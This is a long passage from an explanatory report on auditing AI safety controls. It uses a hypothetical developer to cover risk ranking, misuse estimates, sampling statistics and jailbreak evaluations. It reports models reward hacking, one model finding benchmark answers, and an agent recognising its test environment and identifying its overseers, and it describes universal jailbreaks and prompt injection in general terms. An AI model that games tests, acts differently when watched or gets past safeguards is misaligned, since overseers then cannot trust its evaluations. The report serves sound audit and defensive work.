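Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes it gives the higher rating to the smaller risk. Two users may also rate the same risk in opposite ways, because judging the severity of an uncertain consequence is subjective.

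*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late blog, 2009) uses geometry to explain why risk matrices can rank risks in the wrong order. If risk is likelihood times severity, points of equal risk lie on a curve, but the edges of a matrix's cells are straight. Some risks in a lower-rated cell are therefore greater than some in the higher-rated cell next to it.

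Matrices rank risks worst when likely risks tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare. Suppose that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, that the two add up to 0.75 for every risk on a list, and that the matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A risk with both values between 0.25 and 0.5 lands in the low cell, and its likelihood times its severity is more than 0.125. A risk with one value above 0.5 lands in a medium cell, but its product is less than 0.125. Every "medium" risk is therefore smaller than every "low" one, and ranking them at random would be more accurate. Larkfield's list has a similar pattern, with the homework at the likely, mild end and the theft at the rare, severe end.

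Cox also derived rules for colouring a matrix consistently, so that, for instance, every red risk is greater than every green one. Eight to Late shows that these rules force the whole lowest-likelihood row to be green. Following them therefore makes a matrix less useful for catastrophes. The matrix would mark the theft of Larkfield's weights as green, however terrible the consequences, because the same cell has to cover severe events with almost no chance of happening.

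### The case for a coarse ranking

Cox advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements inside them. Practitioners reply that a matrix gets busy people to agree quickly on what to look at first. In a comment on Eight to Late's post, Glen Alleman describes how a crewed spaceflight programme defines five levels on each axis in engineering terms for each class of risk, such as the propulsion system. A board then gathers the data and decides what to do, without needing to multiply the two scores. According to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), simple scores can also beat intuition when somebody has checked their predictions against real outcomes, but there is very little data on AI catastrophes for such a check.

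The practitioners are right about the top of Larkfield's list. The examiner has time for three jobs, and both methods give the same first two. The PCAOB likewise lets auditors judge whether a material error is reasonably possible without assigning a percentage. But a failure at the bottom of the list may go unexamined for years because of its low score. Larkfield's examiner could guard against this by reserving some days each year to examine a failure of the highest severity, whatever its total score.

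People also commonly re-score a risk to demonstrate that a control is effective, as Pickering notes in *Risk matrices*. Matrices are much weaker evidence when used this way. If Larkfield's managers lower the score for misuse from 15 to 5 after installing a classifier, the change records only their opinion of the classifier.

### Fault trees and event trees

Safety engineers use fault trees and event trees to show how failures combine. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and works forwards, branching at each control that might stop it. Engineers then assign a probability to each branch. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published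 in 1975.

For Larkfield, the unwanted event might be that an attacker gets working nerve-agent instructions from the model. This can happen if the classifier passes the request and the monitoring fails to stop the account in time. It can also happen if a thief copies the weights. Engineers call each of these a minimal cut set, a group of failures that is just enough to cause the event. The classifier and the monitoring back each other up, but no other control can prevent the event once the weights are stolen. The examiner can see this from the drawing before anyone estimates a probability. It is a good reason to examine the security of the weights even though the matrix ranked theft joint last.

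An event tree is just as useful for the escaped agent. After the agent reaches the internet, the alarm either sounds or doesn't. If it sounds, the staff on duty either cut the connection within minutes or don't. The detection score of 2 therefore depends on both a working alarm and somebody awake to hear it.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which developed around these trees, is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that a modern neural network doesn't divide into components like these. Unlike grid equipment, it may also find and exploit ways of failing that nobody knew about. The range of risks is also wider. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition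 and Urgency*, observes that assessments of nuclear plants cover only risks that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Concerns about AI range from biased decisions to the disempowerment of humanity.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method for AI systems. Assessors work through a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace routes to harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

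Bands of this kind partly solve the problem with ordinal scores because each one stands for a range of real quantities, though whoever fills them in still has to use judgement. A chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, combined with damage of between $1 billion and $10 billion, gives an expected loss of between $1 million and $100 million a year. The top of that range is a hundred times the bottom, but an examiner can see how wide it is, and it may still be narrow enough to separate the theft from the homework.

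### Estimating the damage from cyber misuse

Some researchers have gone further and tried to estimate the damage in dollars. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending phishing emails to the most capable states stealing secrets. For each one, they estimated four quantities:

Annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

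As a hypothetical example, if 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, they cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the annual damage triples to $30 million.

The baseline figures came from incident data, mostly from before attackers used AI widely, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. Murray and colleagues then estimated how much AI would change these figures. They tied the estimates to two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking exercises) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). For instance, experts estimated how many more attackers there would be if an AI could solve a particular task.

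The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, and even that required 50 estimates from each person. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and answered again. For wider coverage, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert reviewed its figures for implausible values. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the ranges to produce a spread of possible damage for each scenario.

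The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should probably give a wide range, but some did this much more consistently than others. The correlation between an expert's distance from the other guesses and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One person gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

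Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the risk model multiplies its inputs. The experts expected a much larger increase in total damage than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

Estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025, but fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two likely reasons for the decreases. The simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder these attackers, and they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the most expensive outcomes. The second reason concerns how the damage was estimated rather than cybercrime itself. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

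The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, because they have either got past a company's safeguards or modified an openly available model. The figures therefore describe inherent risk. They could help Larkfield's examiner decide whether ransomware deserves more attention than espionage, but not whether the classifier or the monitoring matters more.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, to estimate the chance that a threat crosses a set threshold. The network Jackson and colleagues describe includes both defences and the attacker's abilities, so an examiner could switch off one defence and see how much the estimate changes. The method needs many estimates. For a variable that depends on ten yes-or-no causes, someone has to supply probabilities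 for 1,024 combinations.

Adding inputs to a model also adds more ways for them to depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues count 10 pairs among five inputs and 45 among ten. Most current models assume that the inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. The 22 experts at the workshop they drew on reached no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

### Asking experts about epidemics

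There is much less past data on biological weapons, so estimates depend even more on experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists and 22 top generalist forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

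The specialists also estimated how much controls would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past the safeguards) and the law required companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. That is a large reduction, but it combines the effect of Larkfield's kind of control with that of a control in a different industry.

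Researchers have been able to check one set of related forecasts against an experiment. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. Before the results came in, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

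| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, but there were only 17 of them, so the comparison is noisy. Together with the earlier survey, the trial suggests that experts can err in both directions. They underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab.

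Estimates of the final harm varied far more. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap.

A gap that wide can reverse a ranking. Suppose that failures of Larkfield's classifier account for a hundredth of the outbreak risk, and that an outbreak costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $500,000 a year on the low estimate and $100 million on the high one. Blocked homework costs $1 million a year, so two well-informed forecasters could rank the two failures in opposite orders even when both use real quantities. The examiner would at least know which assumption they disagreed about, whereas on a matrix the same dispute might appear as a score of 1 from one forecaster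 and 2 from the other.

Evidence can narrow such disputes. After the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions, their estimates of outbreak risk moved noticeably closer together, and the median estimate among those who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some of that agreement may have come from forecasters following the group.

### Capability thresholds as a ranking

Company frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do in a few areas, rather than estimating risk, and require stronger safeguards at higher thresholds. The thresholds work as a ranking because they determine which controls a company must have, and therefore where an examiner has most to check. After OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, an auditor with limited time would have had good reason to start with the controls on cyber misuse.

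Capability levels are ordinal, like the scores on a matrix, but a higher level doesn't always mean more risk. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* compares the biological tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025. The lower tier covered models that could substantially help novices make or obtain dangerous weapons, and the higher tier covered models that could help experts develop new threats, such as agents that could cause a pandemic. The higher tier involves worse weapons, but there are many more novices than experts, so it isn't obvious which tier carries more risk.

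Murray and colleagues object that a company that measures only capability cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. The harm also depends on who wants to attack and how well the targets defend themselves. California's SB 53 quantifies severity by defining catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it leaves companies to decide how likely such an event must be before they act.

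Karnofsky defends rough thresholds because mature risk assessment could take decades, and companies won't stop building models while they wait. He argues that companies should adopt imperfect commitments now and revise them often, and that critics should ask how quickly the revisions come and whether they settle the open questions. This is a good argument for having thresholds but a weaker one for using them to decide what an examiner looks at, because a threshold turns a small difference in capability into a large difference in scrutiny. If Larkfield's March model scores just below the line for biological weapons, the framework may require few safeguards against that risk and the audit plan may set aside no days to test them, though the true risk could be almost the same as for a model just above the line. An examiner who ranks by inherent risk would still test the classifier. Ranking by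 thresholds also leaves out any danger that the framework doesn't cover.

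## Testing whether a control works

Larkfield's examiner has chosen three controls to test this year: the classifier, the isolated environment for testing agents, and the release rule. Under that rule, no model goes on sale until the head of safety and one other executive have read the test results and signed a form. Each control could be badly designed, well designed but not running, or running but still defeated by a clever attacker, so the examiner needs more than one kind of test.

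### Design, operation and strength

Design effectiveness means that a control would achieve its purpose if it ran as specified. The release rule would have a design flaw if it covered new models but not major upgrades to old ones. Operating effectiveness means that the control did run as specified over a period. Even a well-designed release rule would fail in operation if an executive signed blank forms in advance. The PCAOB also counts a control as deficient in operation when the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence. The rule would therefore also be deficient if the executive signed on time but could not understand the test results.

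A safety control must also be hard for a determined adversary to defeat. The PCAOB's concept of design covers this in principle, because a well-designed control has to stop fraud as well as honest error. But auditors test design by asking questions, watching people work and reading documents. These methods work for a rule that requires two signatures, because a careful reader can work out who would have to collude to get around it. A classifier learns from examples what to block, so nobody can find its weak points by reading about it. Even its engineers don't know which requests it will miss until somebody tries them.

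The examiner has to test whether a control can withstand a skilled attacker and whether it ran throughout the period. A skilled attacker may need only an afternoon to get past a classifier that ran on every request for a year, and a much stronger classifier gives no protection on a weekend when an engineer switches it off. Both tests are needed even after a year without incidents, because under the PCAOB's standard an auditor cannot infer that a control is effective from the absence of errors. Larkfield's managers may truthfully report that they know of no misuse when their monitoring has missed it.

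### What the examiner does

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and reperformance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. A walkthrough follows one case from start to finish and usually combines all four.

| Procedure | Release rule | Classifier | Isolated environment |
|---|---|---|---|
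| Inquiry | Ask the head of safety what happens when a test runs late | Ask engineers which requests skip the classifier | Ask staff who can open a route to the internet |
| Observation | Sit in on a release meeting | Watch an engineer install a new version | Watch staff set up a test and respond to an alarm |
| Inspection | Compare the times of the signatures with the time of the launch | Compare the number of requests in the classifier's log with the number the model answered | Read the network settings and the record of changes to them |
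| Walkthrough | Follow one model from its first test result to the day of sale | Follow one flagged request from the customer to the reviewer's decision | Follow one agent test from setup to shutdown |
| Reperformance | Mark the test results again and see whether they support the same decision | Send test requests through the live system and record what comes back | Try to connect to an outside server and see whether the connection fails and the alarm sounds |

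Inquiry alone is never sufficient evidence that a control works, but it can show the examiner where to look. An employee who is asked about late tests might mention that the chief executive once launched a model on a Friday and collected the signatures on Monday. The examiner could then check the dates on every form.

Inspection can show whether the classifier ran on every request. If the model answered 10 million requests in October and the classifier's log holds 9.7 million, then 300,000 requests bypassed the classifier. This comparison covers the whole month without sampling, so the examiner only has to confirm that both counts are accurate. The comparison doesn't show whether the classifier made the right decisions, so the examiner has to test that by sending it requests.

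Industry bodies already describe something close to reperformance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists replication testing and reviews of the developer's methods among the ways an outsider can confirm a developer's work. A replication that reuses only the developer's test requests can check the arithmetic but will miss anything those requests leave out, so the examiner should add new ones.

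The isolated environment needs tests on the running machines because a competent review of the design can miss a mistake in how one device is set up. This happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run, but a misconfigured router had given them a better starting position than AISI intended. Zero Energy was a target for the models, whereas Larkfield's environment is meant to contain them, but the same kind of mistake could occur in either.

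### What 59 clean trials show

The examiner cannot check every case by hand and has to decide how many are enough. Suppose a control fails with probability p each time it runs. It works with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The examiner wants n to be large enough that a bad control would probably have failed at least once. If a bad control is one that fails 5% of the time, and the examiner accepts a 5% chance of being fooled by one, then n must satisfy:

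0.95^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so the examiner needs 59 trials. If the control passes all 59, the examiner can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%. This means that a control with a failure rate of 5% or more would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 trials.

Stricter standards require many more trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures.

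Random sampling works well for some of Larkfield's paperwork. If staff granted 2,000 exemptions from the classifier last year, the examiner can pick 59 at random and check each for two signatures. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation, but an examiner who wants to allow for one missing signature and still support a deviation rate below 5% needs to check 93 forms.

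The examiner must choose the number of trials in advance. If the true failure rate is 5% and Larkfield keeps testing until it gets 59 clean results in a row, it will need about 390 trials on average. A report that mentioned only the last 59 would be accurate but worthless as evidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

Sampling is also no use for a control that seldom runs. If Larkfield released four models last year and followed the rule each time, the same formula supports only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 53%. The examiner should inspect all four releases and rely more on a walkthrough, particularly of the release that management most wanted to hurry.

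The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases that matter and that the failure rate stays the same. Tests from October are weak evidence about December if engineers replaced the classifier in November. Under PCAOB standards, auditors who test a control early decide what further evidence they need for the rest of the period. They may need to test again if the control changes often.

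Random sampling can work well for ordinary use of a model. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI uniformly sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use of their data, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. An automated grader then looked for violations. From the results, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break the harassment policy. When OpenAI tried the method on the previous model and compared the forecasts with what had actually happened, they were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The grader makes mistakes, especially on rare behaviour, but the estimate is still much better than most developers can offer. It assumes that people will use the new model as they used earlier ones, and most of the people sampled were not attacking the model.

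### Why attackers break the formula

An attacker doesn't pick requests at random. A striking measurement of the difference comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. In July 2026 it tested the safeguards on four leading models across chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For each model it ran 1,000 attacks assembled at random from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and another 500 that experts had helped to put together. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these counts:

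| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

An examiner who ran only the random attacks would have put Gemini's failure rate at about 2% and Grok's at about 6%. When experts chose the attacks, the rates were 46% and 77%. The safeguards were the same in both tests, and the difference came from who chose the attacks.

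Results with no failures need careful interpretation for the same reason. A thousand random trials without a failure support a failure rate below 0.3%, but only for attacks drawn at random from that toolkit. The trials were also not really independent, because they combined the same 60 or so techniques. If a developer had trained its safeguards against most of those techniques, trials after the first hundred would add very little evidence.

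The assumption of a stable failure rate also fails. Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it, and the control's failure rate against that attacker jumps from nearly zero to nearly 100%. They can also share it with others. A two-signature rule doesn't normally become much less reliable after one form goes through unsigned.

### Measuring strength by effort

Since a single failure rate means little under attack, evaluators have moved towards measuring how much work it takes to get through. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for a developer:

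1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting an account and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for instance by red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), and have outsiders either collect some of this evidence or assess it.
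4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

An auditor would recognise most of this. The requirements in the first step serve as the audit criteria, and an examiner can test the written justification in the last step. But the developer makes the final decision, and the steps don't specify how much red-teaming is enough.

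AISI and several collaborators tried to fill that gap with *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which describes how an imaginary developer could estimate the effort its safeguards demand of an attacker. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the developer would use this estimate to model how many would-be attackers the extra effort deters. It would keep measuring after release, through continuous testing or a bounty programme, so that it could respond before the risk crossed a set limit. The example allows one month for that response. Larkfield could adopt the same approach, but an examiner would have to test whether its team can respond in the time allowed, as well as whether the classifier works.

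By this measure, safeguards have improved. AISI reported in December 2025 that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly, although every system it tested was still vulnerable. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* also reports that the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. Expert time may not remain a useful measure for long, however, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

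### Recent results and what a clean one means

A large public competition in 2025, organised by the security company Gray Swan and hosted by AISI, measured how much persistence helps an attacker. Between 8 March and 6 April, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Only around 62,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.4%, but every model failed at least once in every category of attack. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that a first attempt broke the rules in 20% to 60% of cases, and that after ten attempts nearly all succeeded. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time, so even the strongest of those agents needed a way to stop repeated attempts.

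In spring 2026, AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against cyber misuse. In six hours, it developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including long tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. An examiner would consider this test unfinished, because it established the weakness but the only evidence of the repair is management's word, which counts as inquiry.

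OpenAI put far more effort into GPT-5.6, using over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, as well as human testers. Even so, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The security company Penligent relays this from OpenAI's system card, along with OpenAI's statement that it reproduced and fixed the specific attacks AISI reported. AISI expected more testing to uncover similar attacks.

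OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Less than three weeks later, FAR.AI reported that it had found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. The fixes may have worked. But FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques and deliberately left out more complex and expensive attacks, so AISI's specialists might still have broken the model again in an afternoon. The two results are compatible, but a customer who had seen only FAR.AI's would think much better of the safeguards than one who had also seen AISI's.

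A finding of no universal jailbreak is useful evidence that people with a given level of skill, budget and set of tools did not find one by a given date. The same search found a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 for about $58, but found none on two other models after spending more than $14,200 on each. An attacker who only copies published tricks will probably give up on those two. The finding doesn't rule out a better attack, or a narrow one that works on a single request, which could be all that someone with one dangerous question needs. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* states that a clean result does not certify a model as secure.

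People can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that outside bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Shortly after the launch, somebody claimed to have one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company said it wasn't a real jailbreak. Larkfield's examiner should agree on the definition before testing starts, when nobody knows whom it will favour.

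The examiner also needs to know which layer of protection a figure describes. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. These figures measure only the models' own refusals. Separate classifiers can block requests that the models don't refuse, so the 41% that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't refuse is not the share of attacks that would succeed for a customer. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks against new models, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. This regression testing is good evidence that known weaknesses remain fixed, but it provides no evidence about new ones.

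A classifier that blocked everything would pass every one of these tests. Anthropic says it sets its classifiers' boundary with a "safety margin", where it blocks harmless requests that look a little like dangerous ones, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The examiner should therefore record how many harmless requests Larkfield's classifier blocked on the day of the test and check later that the figure hasn't dropped, because a drop may mean that somebody loosened the classifier after the examiner left.

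A monitor is harder to test than a classifier because the result depends on which misbehaviour the testers choose to imitate. In November 2026 AISI published a case study in which this choice alone could make a monitor look more reliable than it was.

### Comparing models on fixed scenarios

An examiner can remove one source of variation by giving every model the same tasks. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in early December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between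 AI Models* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates describe the models, but they also affect how much Larkfield's controls have to handle. If Larkfield's agents ran on a model that cheated half the time instead of 0.8% of the time, its isolated environment and its staff would have to deal with about 60 times as many shortcuts. After such a switch, last year's clean test of the environment would be much weaker evidence that the environment works. Even at the 0.8% rate, an agent that has 100 such opportunities to cheat each day will cheat at least once on more than half of all days, if each occasion is independent.

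The tracker also measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two Gemini 4 models, the best results, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 0.16% for the best model and 17% for the worst. Google had the best results on this test but, with a different model, one of the poorest on the other, so an examiner can't assume that a developer that does well on one kind of failure will do well on another.

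Twenty-five scenarios are also a small sample of the situations an agent may meet. Running each one hundreds of times gives a precise figure for those 25 but no information about any others. If a model never cheated in any of them, an evaluator could conclude only that it cheats in fewer than about 11% of situations, and only if Gray Swan had drawn the 25 at random.

Another benchmark, CheatBench, shows how much the choice of scenarios matters. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety released it in October, using different scenarios from Gray Swan's. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's tracker. That was still the best score of any model on CheatBench, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. On Gray Swan's list, four OpenAI models finished ahead of Opus 5.5. Some of the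 models had changed between the two tests, but a developer with both results could honestly quote whichever it preferred. Larkfield's examiner should choose the scenarios before seeing any scores.

### Models that recognise a test

All this evidence about models' behaviour depends on a model acting the same way in a test as in real use. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and then the trials are no longer a fair sample of its behaviour.

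An agent that recognises tests can be much more likely to pass them. Suppose Larkfield's agent breaks its rules in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will fail 2% of tests on average. Its chance of completing 59 trials without a failure is 30%, compared with 0.2% for an agent that fails 10% of the time in every setting.

Models could already tell tests from real use fairly well in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or real use. Given a random example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

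In 2026 the evidence became more specific. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web-research test called BrowseComp, had worked out which test it was taking and found the answers. In April AISI described testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. None of these findings shows how often today's models recognise tests, so an examiner can't simply adjust a score to account for it.

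Examiners can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in that reasoning. Reading it would therefore have missed the other 28%. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, so counting written remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests.

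Realistic tests help more. OpenAI's method rewrites the last reply in old conversations, which are real and so contain few signs of being a test. This is harder to do for agents, because the examiner would also have to copy a customer's files, tools and websites.

Recognising a test affects some of Larkfield's controls more than others. The release rule doesn't involve a model, though executives may follow it more carefully when an examiner is present. The classifier only sorts requests and is unlikely to work differently during a test. The problem is worst for the isolated environment. If the agent notices that it is in a test and doesn't try to leave, the examiner learns little about whether the environment would have contained it. It is better to test the containment directly, with a program designed only to try to escape.

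### Grading what the examiner finds

Some of the faults an examiner finds are much worse than others. The PCAOB sorts faults in financial controls into three grades. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Grade | Meaning | Who must receive it in writing | Possible finding at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The control's design or operation does not let staff prevent or detect errors in time | Management | One exemption form lacks its second signature |
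| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those overseeing the company's reporting | The board's audit committee | The alarm in the isolated environment rings in an office that is empty at weekends |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will neither prevent nor detect a material error in time | Management and the audit committee | Requests from one partner's app have skipped the classifier since October |

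The grade depends on how likely a failure is and how large the error could be, not on whether an error has happened. The partner's app would be a material weakness even if its customers had asked only harmless questions. The auditor also considers faults in combination. If somebody had opened a route to the internet for software updates, and the alarm rang in an empty office, the two faults together could be a material weakness even if neither was one by itself. Another control can compensate for a fault only if it is precise enough to stop a material error. Larkfield's monitoring would compensate for a gap in the classifier only if reviewers suspended accounts before users could act on the answers.

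An auditor who finds a single material weakness must give an adverse opinion. An examiner who applied the definition of material weakness strictly to AI safety would have to fail every developer every year, because AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, often within hours. Customers could not then use the opinions to tell a model that costs $58 to break from one that withstood $14,200 of attempts.

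The criteria could solve this by stating how strong a control must be. Suppose an outside body decided that Larkfield's classifier must withstand ten days of work by five skilled testers. A universal jailbreak after six hours would then be a material weakness, while one after three weeks would be a deficiency to repair. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary and would need to rise as attackers improved, but two examiners could apply them and reach the same conclusion.

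The size of the possible harm is a harder problem. In accounting, a company generally can't overstate a balance by more than the amount it recorded, so the auditor has an upper limit. The harm from a failed classifier against biological weapons has no such limit, and the accounting test of a "reasonable possibility" excludes remote chances. For the worst harms, it would make sense to ignore likelihood at first and report any confirmed fault to the board as at least a significant deficiency. The board would get some false alarms, but it can tolerate them.

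Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the attacker gains nothing new, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

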